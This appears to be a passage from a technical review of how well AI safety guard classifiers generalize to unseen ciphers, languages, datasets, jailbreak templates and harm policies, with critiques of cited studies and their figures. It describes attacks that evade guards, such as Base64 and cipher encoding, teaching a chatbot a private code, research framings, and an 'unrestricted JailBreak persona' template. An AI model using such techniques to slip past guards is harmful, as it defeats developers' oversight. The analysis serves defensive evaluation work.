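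After the release, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim. According to the company, some outputs had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

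## Languages and ciphers the guard was not trained on

Ciphers and encodings were among the most successful attack strategies in Anthropic's public demonstration, even though the classifiers had been trained on similar ones. A guard can still process the text of an unfamiliar paraphrase or role-play, but it may be unable to extract any meaning from an unfamiliar language or code.

Suppose that harmful and harmless requests look alike to a guard once they are in a cipher F. It then flags both at the same rate q:

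P(flag | harmful, F) = P(flag | harmless, F) = q

Recall on that cipher equals the false-positive rate, and changing the threshold moves both together.

An unfamiliar language or cipher is dangerous only when the chatbot can read it and the guard cannot. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) adopts an earlier explanation of such attacks, which is that a chatbot's pretraining covers more languages and codes than its safety training does. Using a guard much smaller than the chatbot adds a second mismatch, between what the two models can read. A developer can decode the text before the guard sees it, block text that is coded or unreadable, or use a guard that can read the language or code directly.

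### Decoding before classifying

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested decoding in a small guard that runs locally. A program searches each prompt for Base64, decodes what it finds and marks the result with the word "DECODED". An English-language embedding model with 33 million parameters converts the text into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier turns these into a score between 0 and 1. They trained the classifier on 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection and 13,000 ordinary ones, with no synthetic disguises.

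| Attack | Prompts | Flagged at threshold 0.25 | Flagged at threshold 0.03 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64, decoded first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.63 |
| Request with meaningless characters added | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.79 |
| Request hidden in a harmless-looking structure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0.05 |

A program decoded the Base64 prompts into plain English, which the guard was trained on, so the guard did not need to generalize to Base64. Without this step, the guard caught only 7% of the Base64 prompts. Decoding takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per prompt.

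The main limitation is that the program decodes only Base64. A prompt in hexadecimal or Morse code would reach the classifier still encoded, and every new code would need its own decoder. Detecting encoded text is also difficult. The published rule looks for any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, which includes every letter and digit, so it would match almost any English word. The working program is presumably stricter. The test included no harmless Base64 prompts, so it doesn't show whether decoding lets the guard distinguish them from harmful ones.

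A language model can serve as a more general decoder. Sharma and colleagues used one when grading answers in their automated test of Constitutional Classifiers. One model read the attacker's prompt and wrote instructions for undoing any disguise in the answer, and another model call followed them to give the grader plain English. In a live guard, this would add at least one call to a capable model, and the attacker could still use a code that the model could not decode.

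The guard missed all of the structured prompts at the default threshold, even though they were in readable English. Detecting a disguised request therefore requires more than being able to read it.

Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 structured prompts with no false positives among 2,000 harmless ones. They found that threshold by trying several on the same 60 prompts. The usable range was very narrow, because the highest reported score for a harmless prompt was 0.027 and recall fell to 75% at 0.04, 33% at 0.06 and zero from 0.07 upwards. A fair test would fix the threshold at 0.03 and use new structured and harmless prompts.

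The samples are also small. Catching 60 out of 60 prompts is compatible with a true recall as low as about 94%, and 100 out of 100 with about 96%. Even these limits assume independent prompts, but the structured prompts had such similar scores that many may have shared a template.

More seriously, the published figures contradict each other. The paper reports that most structured prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, below the threshold that supposedly caught them all. It also reports 95.2% precision at the 0.25 threshold, so 4.8% of flagged prompts were harmless. Given the reported recall, that is about 120 of the 2,000 harmless prompts, but none could have been flagged if the highest harmless score was 0.027. Lowering the threshold cannot remove false positives, so the claim that there were none at 0.03 is unreliable.

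Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold only when the program detects phrases typical of structured attacks, such as "For educational purposes". This would limit false positives, but it would make the guard depend on an explicit list of disguises.

### Flagging coded text whatever it contains

Under its published template, Anthropic's input classifier checks whether a conversation meets either of two criteria. One is about chemical weapons, and the other is met if the user tries to teach the chatbot a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, "regardless of the actual content of the cipher or encryption". The classifier should also flag any conversation too obfuscated to understand. Sharma and colleagues published a similar template for the untrained output classifier they used as a comparison, and it covers any answer written in a cipher.

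The rule made sense because the output classifier did not receive the prompt. If a user tried to agree on a private code with the chatbot, the input classifier had to stop the attempt.

A guard can also catch a cipher that appears in no training set. Suppose a user replaces every letter with the name of a fish, gives the chatbot the key and asks a question in the new code. The guard can flag the prompt without decoding the question, because the prompt contains a key. It would flag a birthday greeting in the same code for the same reason. On this cipher, its recall and false-positive rate would both be 100%, and the generalization gap would look small even though the guard had not recognized any harmful content.

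If the transformations that Anthropic withheld from training included ciphers, the rule could explain some of the classifiers' success on those ciphers, but the published results do not show how much.

The rule also blocks harmless uses. A student might ask for help with a homemade cipher, or a novelist might teach the chatbot an invented language. The instruction to flag unintelligible text could also affect people who write in a real language that the guard reads poorly. Anthropic's classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but that figure doesn't measure how often these users are refused. If one conversation in 2,000 involved a code, blocking all of them would add only 0.05 points. Sharma and colleagues give no separate figure for harmless coded text.

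A developer might reasonably accept this drawback in a guard against chemical weapons, but it would be harder to justify in a general guard whose users write in many languages.

A guard may also behave as if it had such a rule when nobody intended it. The main test set for Reflex-Guard contained 2,568 harmful prompts, of which 800 were in Bengali. The guard's training data contained no Bengali and its embedding model was English, yet its overall recall was 95.9%. Even if all its misses were in Bengali, it must have caught about 87% of the Bengali prompts. It may have detected harmful content, or it may have flagged the prompts because the script was unfamiliar. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because all its harmless prompts came from the same ordinary collection as those in training.

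### Languages new to the guard but familiar to its base model

To test whether a guard can rely on its base model's knowledge of a language, researchers need to know which languages were new to the guard and which were also new to the base model. Developers often publish the first list but seldom the second.

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a multilingual model on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, most of them machine-translated from English. Translation seems to preserve the labels well. When people labeled samples in English and in translation, the majority labels for the two versions had an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual labelers agreed with one another much less (0.46), so deciding what counted as harmful was the harder problem.

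The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compares PolyGuard with several other guards on toxic prompts in many languages, using F1 instead of recall. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but its developers translated their training data into only 15 languages besides the originals. In the table, "new" marks a language missing from the guard's published list. For WildGuard, which was trained mostly on English, it marks any language other than English.

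| Guard | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Russian | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 17.3 (new) | 41.5 (new) | 63.9 (new) | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 46.6 (new) | 50.7 (new) | 48.9 (new) | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 84.9 | 74.6 (new) | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.2 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 85.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 92.1 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 91.9 | 83.9 |

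The Qwen3Guard scores are for its strict mode, which counts controversial prompts as harmful.

Indonesian provides the clearest comparison. PolyGuard, which was not trained on it, scored 74.6, and the larger Qwen3Guard, which was, scored 75.3. Both guards scored much lower in Indonesian than in English, so the drop may have more to do with the Indonesian test prompts than with a lack of training. The guards have different base models and training sets, so this is only suggestive.

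Strong performance in English does not always transfer to other languages. WildGuard had the highest English score in the table but almost failed in Arabic. PolyGuard did much better than WildGuard on Indonesian, although neither guard had trained on that language. PolyGuard had trained on many more languages and used a different base model, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

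Increasing Qwen3Guard's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its English score by 1.9 points and its average score in 30 other languages, which had little coverage in its training data, by 11.7 points. The larger guards therefore had a smaller gap between English and the other languages. This is similar to the result of Sharma and colleagues' scaling experiment and fits the idea that much of the transfer comes from the base model's reading ability.

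Llama Guard 3 had almost no gap between supported and unsupported languages, but its scores were low on both. *PL-Guard* (2025) lists eight languages that Llama Guard supports. The Qwen comparison gives separate scores for four of these and for six unsupported languages, and Llama Guard 3's average F1 was about 48 in each group.

Kumar and colleagues report recall for some languages on a separate collection of toxic texts. PolyGuard, which was trained on Portuguese and Thai but not Ukrainian, flagged 84.3% of the harmful texts in Portuguese, 46.5% in Thai and 65.2% in Ukrainian. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11.5% in Thai, which it officially supports, and 9.6% in Ukrainian.

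These figures show that a guard's list of supported languages is a poor predictor of its recall. Training on a language may still help, since the Thai and Ukrainian figures come from datasets that define toxicity differently. Ukrainian is also an easy case for transfer because PolyGuard had trained on Russian, a closely related language.

### Ciphers and languages the base model reads poorly

Verma and colleagues held out languages and ciphers in the same experiment. Their guard, OMNIGuard, is a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than the guards in the Qwen comparison. To choose which layer to read, they compared the model's activations for English sentences eᵢ with those for their translations lᵢ:

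U = average similarity(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average similarity(eᵢ, lⱼ), where i ≠ j

A high U means that a sentence resembles its own translation more than it resembles the translations of other sentences. Layer 57 had the highest U for natural languages. Ciphers had a much lower U, which suggests that the model represented little of the enciphered text's meaning.

The researchers translated 2,800 labelled English prompts into 52 languages and 20 ciphers. They trained the probe on 29 languages and eight ciphers, then tested it on 24 other languages and 12 other ciphers. Many of the held-out languages and ciphers closely resembled ones used in training. The training set included Bosnian, for example, and the test set included Croatian and Serbian. Eight of the held-out ciphers were Caesar ciphers that differed from those in training only in how far they shifted each letter. Base64, Basque and Amharic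 were probably harder, but the paper gives no separate results for them.

Average accuracy was 84.9% over all 73 languages and ciphers and 81.9% on the held-out ones, which implies a gap of about six points between seen and unseen ones. However, the paper's separate averages for natural languages and ciphers imply an overall average below 84.9%, which would reduce the gap to between one and two points.

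Either gap is small, but the test sets make the scores hard to interpret. Five of the seven appear to contain only harmful prompts, while the other two are about half harmless. The evidence for this is that one weak classifier scored almost zero on the five and about 50% on the two, exactly as a guard that flagged nothing would. A guard that flagged a share q of all prompts without reading them would therefore have an average accuracy of

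(5q + 2 × 0.5) / 7

That is 14% if it flags nothing and 86% if it flags everything. The last column below uses this formula to show how often a guard would have to flag ciphered prompts at random to match its actual score.

| Guard | Accuracy, widely used languages | Accuracy, less-resourced languages | Accuracy, ciphers | Random flagging that would match the cipher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% | 16.5% | 3% |
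| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% | 10% |
| OMNIGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% | 82% |
| AegisGuard, strict version | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% | 96% |

Nvidia's AegisGuard had the highest score on ciphers, probably because it flagged nearly all of them, while WildGuard let nearly all of them through. Probably neither guard could read them. OMNIGuard, which scored 73.1%, may have read some of the ciphers, but a guard that can't read ciphers could reach the same score. OMNIGuard's score also combines results on ciphers from the training set with results on held-out ones.

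The two test sets that include harmless text are more informative, because a guard can score higher on the harmful-only sets just by flagging more. On one of the two, a collection of online comments, OMNIGuard's accuracy was 93.2% in English and 72.8% in the held-out languages and ciphers. Because about half the comments are harmless, the share of harmful comments it missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged add up to about 14 points in English and 54 in the held-out group. Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned PolyGuard on the same 37 languages and ciphers. It did slightly better than OMNIGuard on both sets that include harmless text, and its lower overall average came entirely from the harmful-only sets.

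Verma and colleagues tested how well the base model could read each language and cipher by asking it to classify the sentiment of sentences. OMNIGuard was generally more accurate where the model did better on this task. In some cases, though, OMNIGuard was fairly accurate even when the model's sentiment accuracy was close to chance. The activations might contain information that the model did not use in its answers, or the probe might have flagged most of the text that the model could not read.

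This check is the closest these studies come to separating languages new to the guard from languages new to its base model. It measures what the model can read, which is more useful than knowing whether a language appeared in pretraining. A better test would report recall and false-positive rate for each held-out language alongside the model's reading score.

A probe on the chatbot's own activations avoids any mismatch in reading ability between guard and chatbot, but outside developers usually lack access to those activations. A separate guard would need to process languages and ciphers about as well as the chatbot does, which could make it expensive to run.

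A guard can fail to recognize a disguised request even when it can read the text. Verma and colleagues trained a version of OMNIGuard on English alone and tested it on text stored in short Python programs, which a 70-billion-parameter model should have little trouble reading. Its accuracy was close to 50%, no better than chance. With fewer than five examples of the new format, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. However, the harmful items were requests and the harmless ones were online comments, so the guard may have learned to tell requests from comments.

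## Whole datasets held out, and prompts written after training

Many public collections of attacks make it easy for a guard to classify prompts by their source, as Verma and colleagues' guard may have done with Python code. Researchers can check for this by leaving whole datasets out of training or by writing new prompts that no guard has seen. Guards have performed much worse in both kinds of test, but a new dataset usually differs from the old ones in more than how its attacks are disguised.

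### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The datasets cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, extraction attacks (attempts to make a chatbot reveal hidden information, here a password) and ordinary harmless text. Some of the attacks ask for nothing dangerous, so "harmful" has a broader meaning here than in most guard research. Fomin merged two of the datasets because they used the same password prompt, leaving 17.

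The guard was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. Fomin then trained 17 probes, each on all the datasets but one, and tested each probe on the missing dataset. The AUC fell 8.4 points to 0.912, so the chance that a random attack ranked below a random harmless prompt rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC fell 8.0 points for a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, and about 15 and 16 points for two small Qwen models.

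Part of this drop may come from pooling scores across probes rather than from worse recognition of attacks. The AUC of 0.912 combines scores from 17 probes, and some of these may score every input higher than others do. The best threshold did vary widely, from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another. This variation is still a problem in practice, because a guard needs a single threshold for all sources.

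Six datasets came with official test sets, which allows a comparison for each. The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, so small gaps between them mean little.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, attempts to override instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
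| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Ordinary company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulation of context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Performance also fell on undisguised requests. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of mostly plain harmful requests. When Fomin held out each in turn, the probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. A recall of 40% on disguised HarmBench requests could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of the disguise.

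Wang and colleagues found even larger drops after training probes on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets. On other datasets of plain harmful requests, recall was 0–31% for HarmBench and 0.4–43% for AdvBench, depending on the model and the training data. One of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while the harmless set is mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would miss AdvBench requests, which typically begin with a verb such as "Suggest".

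The training data in these experiments made the task easy. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. Training on more datasets probably helps. On the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the training set, while Fomin's flagged 91%. However, Fomin's probe had trained on HarmBench, which the model represents in much the same way as AdvBench, so some of the improvement may come from that one similar dataset. Training on data similar to the test data had a similar effect in Mintun and colleagues' image experiments.

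### How a probe can learn the dataset

A shortcut might arise in the email data, for example. Fomin's training data includes 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, all harmless, and about 10,000 from LLMail, a competition to write prompt injections, all harmful. The two sets differ in format and style as well as in whether they contain a hidden instruction. Fomin laid out every LLMail prompt as a subject followed by a body. A classifier can reduce its training error by using any feature that separates the two sets, and a fixed layout is easier to detect than a hidden instruction.

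A probe that relies on layout can still do well on an ordinary test, because the test emails come from the same two sources as the training emails. When Enron is left out of training, most of the remaining emails contain attacks, so a probe may learn to treat emails in general as suspicious. Consistent with this, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron test emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, but 17.4% when it had not. Fomin did not test whether the email format was the cause.

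The shortcut is simplest when every prompt in a dataset has the same label, as in 11 of the 17 datasets. Every Mosscap prompt is an attack and begins with the same instruction to protect a secret password, so a probe can classify the whole dataset correctly by detecting that instruction.

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main probe, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that are often easier to interpret. Guessing would have been right 5.6% of the time. The activations therefore contain the information needed for the shortcut, but this doesn't show that the guard used it. Datasets also differ in the attacks they contain, so a classifier could identify many of them from the meaning of their prompts.

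Fomin's next test looked at how much the guard's use of each feature depended on a particular dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight that a probe trained on all the data gives to feature j, and let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight after retraining without dataset i. The retention of the feature is its lowest ratio across the datasets:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, which was true of 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%). The share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. A feature with low retention isn't necessarily spurious. For example, a feature that detects password requests would lose most of its weight without Mosscap because hardly any of the other training data contains such requests.

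Removing these 14 features lowered AUC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points. If the features caused the gap, removing them should have narrowed it, so Fomin does not claim that they cause it. Other features may carry the same information.

Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps a classifier recognise attacks, so a developer cannot delete it without losing accuracy on some datasets. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried, including reweighting the training data, raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

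The gap was also large in datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, averaging 12.5 points across five of them, even though a prompt's source does not determine its label there. A probe could still learn how attacks are usually phrased in such a dataset, or what its creators counted as an attack. Leaving a dataset out of training removes these cues, along with any topics and techniques that only it contains. The 8.4 points therefore measure how much an ordinary test overstates performance on a new source of prompts, but they don't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar disguises.

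### Existing guards on the same datasets

Fomin also ran several publicly available guards on these prompts. Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2 are small classifiers for detecting injections and jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3 is meant to detect harmful content. The "judge" is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a short instruction to label each prompt safe or unsafe. The last row shows the probe, tested on datasets left out of training, with its threshold set to match Llama Guard's false-positive rate.

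| Guard | Harmful requests flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | Injections in outside text flagged | Password extraction flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% | 4.4% |
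| Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 3.0% |

The low scores on injections are partly due to a mismatch between guard and task. An instruction to forward someone's search history may not fall under any of Llama Guard's definitions of harm. The probe had also been trained on other injection datasets. A large difference between two columns therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a guard failed to generalize.

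*GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but an F1 of zero on prompts from JailbreakBench, a newer benchmark. The detector probably scored zero because it looks for signs of an injection or jailbreak, and JailbreakBench's basic prompts have none. They are plain requests, for instance for a phishing email, and in Fomin's test ProtectAI v2 flagged no plain harmful requests at all. The paper instead treats the two scores as evidence that the detector memorised public prompts and could not generalize to later attacks.

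Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, which looks more like a failure to recognize harmful requests in disguise. This interpretation assumes the jailbreak datasets contain such requests, and not all jailbreak collections do.

### Prompts written for the test

A newly written prompt cannot have been in a guard's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guards on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts present a request as academic research, corporate security work or a customer's personal emergency.

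All nine guards in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young concludes that benchmark scores can mislead and that developers should choose guards mainly by how well they generalize.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because the two groups contain very different shares of harmless prompts. By Young's category counts, 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that never flagged anything would be 38.5% accurate on the published prompts and 6.9% accurate on the new ones, a gap of nearly 32 points.

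Young's totals determine recall only to within a few points, because Young does not report how each guard classified the ten new harmless prompts. The recall columns below therefore give ranges.

| Guard | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Recall, published | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
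| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points because the mix of prompts differed between the two groups. Its recall was about the same on both, and it missed most of the harmful prompts in each. Qwen3Guard did perform worse on the new prompts. Its recall fell by 53 to 62 points, which is too much to be explained by the smaller number of new prompts.

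The small gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is weak evidence that it is a good guard. It correctly flagged about half of the harmful prompts in both groups and wrongly flagged 25.7% of the harmless ones. A guard that flagged prompts at random would have no gap in recall. Some of its errors were failures to give a verdict. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Young counts only 12.5% of harmful prompts as allowed through, although the guard failed to flag about half, so the program that read its responses probably found no clear verdict for many of the rest.

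### Jailbreak templates and new kinds of harm

Most of the new prompts contain different requests from the published ones, rather than the same requests in a new style, so Qwen3Guard's loss is not strong evidence about disguises. One example is a request for ways to extract proprietary information from a competitor's employees, and another is a request that a company ignore its policy and refund a purchase made eight months earlier. A guard trained on violence, weapons and hate speech might understand these requests and still classify them as harmless.

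Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's "boundary cases" include the question "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?", which most people would consider a sensible safety question. Averaged over the ten guards, 88% of verdicts on this group count as missed harm. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (an agreement score of 0.89), but the guards' developers may have defined harm differently.

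The published prompts have the opposite problem. About 700 of the 800 harmful ones come from two collections of jailbreaks, and many jailbreaks circulate as templates to which a user adds a request. Young quotes one template that tells the model it has been replaced by an unrestricted model called "JailBreak". The quoted part contains no harmful request, and its label seems to depend on its form. Two of Young's own prompts are similar. One gives the model a persona with no restrictions, and the other tells the model that its safety filters are disabled. Young does not report how many of the collected templates include a request.

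An empty template contains no hidden harm for a guard to recognise, though a developer may have good reasons to block it because a harmful request is likely to follow. A guard that judged only the content would lose a point for letting the template through, while one that had memorised typical jailbreak openings would gain a point for blocking it. The published prompts therefore partly reward the behaviour described by the list hypothesis, while the new prompts mostly reward detecting subtle harm in ordinary language. Scores could fall from the published prompts to the new ones because the tasks differ, even if no guard had memorised anything.

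Young also suggests that some published prompts were in the guards' training data, a problem known as benchmark contamination, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. The guards' training data are not fully known, but a guard trained on Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 dataset could have seen some of the prompts, because that dataset draws on the Do-Anything-Now collection, which also supplied many of Young's published jailbreaks. Contamination cannot have helped every guard much, however, because Llama Guard 3 flagged only about a fifth of the published harmful prompts.

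These explanations need different tests. If a guard has memorised prompts, lightly rewording the published ones should lower its recall. To measure generalization to new framings, a researcher could put the same JailbreakBench requests into both published and newly invented framings. Keeping the requests the same would remove most of the disagreement about what counts as harm.

### Overfitting to a definition of harm

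Many guards receive a policy along with each prompt. The policy lists and defines categories of forbidden content, so a company should be able to adapt the guard by editing the list. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards follow a new policy, using FinancialRisk, a dataset of requests with eight categories for financial companies, including the disclosure of confidential information and misconduct in financial services.

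On the financial policy, four of the five guards had a lower F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) than general-purpose models from the same families that had no special training as guards. Llama Guard 3, for example, scored 0.65, against 0.81 for Llama 3.1. For both models, about 80% of the flagged requests were harmful, but Llama Guard found 55% of the harmful requests and Llama 3.1 found 83%. Specialised training seems a likely cause, although Llama Guard also did worse than Llama 3.1 on Aegis 2.0, whose categories resemble those Llama Guard was trained on.

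Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on Aegis 2.0, with and without changes to the policy. Their method, Augmented Policy Training, leaves the requests unchanged and varies the definitions of harm in two ways.

- Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If the request is harmful, at least one category that it violates has to remain.
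- Guideline editing uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change a definition or add a category so that a previously harmless request becomes forbidden. For example, a request for insulting words is safe under the original policy but unsafe once the harassment category forbids lists of insults.

The edits give the same request different labels under different policies, so the guard has to read the policy to get both right. The reasoning is similar to the augmentation hypothesis, in which each disguise appears with both harmful and harmless content. The varied examples, 16,344 using deletion and 7,752 using editing, are added to the 24,096 originals.

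| Model and training | F1 on Aegis 2.0 | Precision on FinancialRisk | Recall on FinancialRisk | F1 on FinancialRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no guard training | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fixed policy | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, varied policies | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no guard training | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed policy | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
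| Gemma 2 2B, varied policies | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Training on varied policies raised recall on the financial categories by 20 points or more for both models, compared with training on a fixed policy, and F1 on the original categories stayed the same. For Gemma, however, varied training mostly reversed a decline caused by fixed-policy training, and the model scored no better than it had before any guard training. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, was also lower with varied training, so some of the gain in recall may come from the models flagging more requests overall.

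The benefit was clearer when the guards had to name the category that a request violated. After training on a fixed policy, Llama scored 0.02 and Gemma 0.01 on FinancialRisk, possibly because they answered with category numbers memorised from Aegis 2.0, such as S3 for criminal planning, which have other meanings in the financial policy. Renumbering the categories during training prevents this. After training on varied policies, the models scored 0.39 and 0.34, which is still low but higher than either model's score before guard training.

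A larger training set does not explain the improvement. When Liu and colleagues duplicated the original Aegis examples until the set was as large as the augmented one, Llama's F1 on FinancialRisk was 0.67, slightly lower than without the duplicates. Deletion alone raised F1 to 0.77. With editing alone, the guard caught every harmful request, but half of the requests it flagged were harmless.

The false positives probably come from another shortcut. Edits only turn harmless requests into harmful ones, so with editing alone, every example with an altered policy is labeled harmful. A guard could learn that an unfamiliar policy means the request is harmful, and the financial policy was unfamiliar. Deletion adds thousands of harmless requests with altered policies, which makes that rule unreliable. But neither method turns a harmful request into an allowed one, so the guards never had to learn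 that a policy can permit something they would usually flag.

The evidence for transfer to other fields is weaker. On a set of harmful medical requests, Llama's recall was 0.99 after training with varied policies, 0.94 with a fixed policy and 0.95 without guard training. That test contained no harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the guard could tell the two apart. On Do-Not-Answer, which mixes familiar and new categories of harmful requests, varied training raised Llama's recall from 0.62 to 0.78 but lowered Gemma's from 0.64 to 0.57. The researchers had also used a separate sample of 800 FinancialRisk examples while developing their method, so they already knew the financial policy, although it was new to the guards.

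Liu and colleagues studied new definitions of harm, not deliberate jailbreaks that disguise a request. Their technique could still help interpret Young's findings. A researcher could give Qwen3Guard a policy that explicitly forbids corporate espionage and refund fraud, then rerun the new prompts. If recall recovered, the original definitions would largely explain the earlier misses. If it stayed low, the researcher would still need to check whether the guard followed the new policy on plain versions of the same requests before attributing the misses to the framing.

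## Leaving out attack families, and training on undisguised requests only

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares training on disguised requests with training on plain ones, a comparison that Peng and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers did not report. However, its defence changes the chatbot itself and is not a separate guard.

### Training on fifteen plain requests

AttentionSwitch acts on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one token to another. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and selects 20% of the heads. While the model reads a prompt, AttentionSwitch multiplies the output o of each selected head by a positive number α:

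ô = α · o, with α between 0.2 and 5

The value of α depends on the head's own activations at that token. The defence can therefore strengthen or weaken a head's contribution, but it cannot make the head produce a different kind of signal. The defence has on the order of 10,000 learned parameters, in models with 7 to 27 billion.

Obidov and colleagues trained the model to answer 15 harmful prompts with the kind of refusal it already gave, and 15 harmless prompts with its usual answers. In the main version, the harmful prompts were five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people, and five GCG attacks, in which a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a request. Three other versions each used 15 harmful prompts of a single kind.

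The researchers tested every version on five chat models, with 235 new prompts for each of nine attack types. Six of the nine use automated searches for token strings. The other three are plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR's model-rewritten prompts. The table gives the average share of prompts that the five models rejected. The last column covers harmless questions with alarming words, such as "shoot" in a question about how to shoot a goal in football.

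| Harmful training prompts | Plain | Human-written | GCG | PAIR | All nine types | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.4% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain | 99.3% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG | 99.1% | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% | 11.4% |
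| 5 of each | 99.7% | 88.7% | 97.6% | 92.3% | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests alone gave an average rejection rate of 96.44%, compared with 96.58% for the mixture. Repeating the mixed training with three random seeds gave 96.74%, so the difference is within random variation. On human-written jailbreaks, the plain version did better than the mixed one, although the mixed one had trained on five of them. Most of the gain came from DeepSeek and OpenChat, the two models that initially rejected the fewest attacks.

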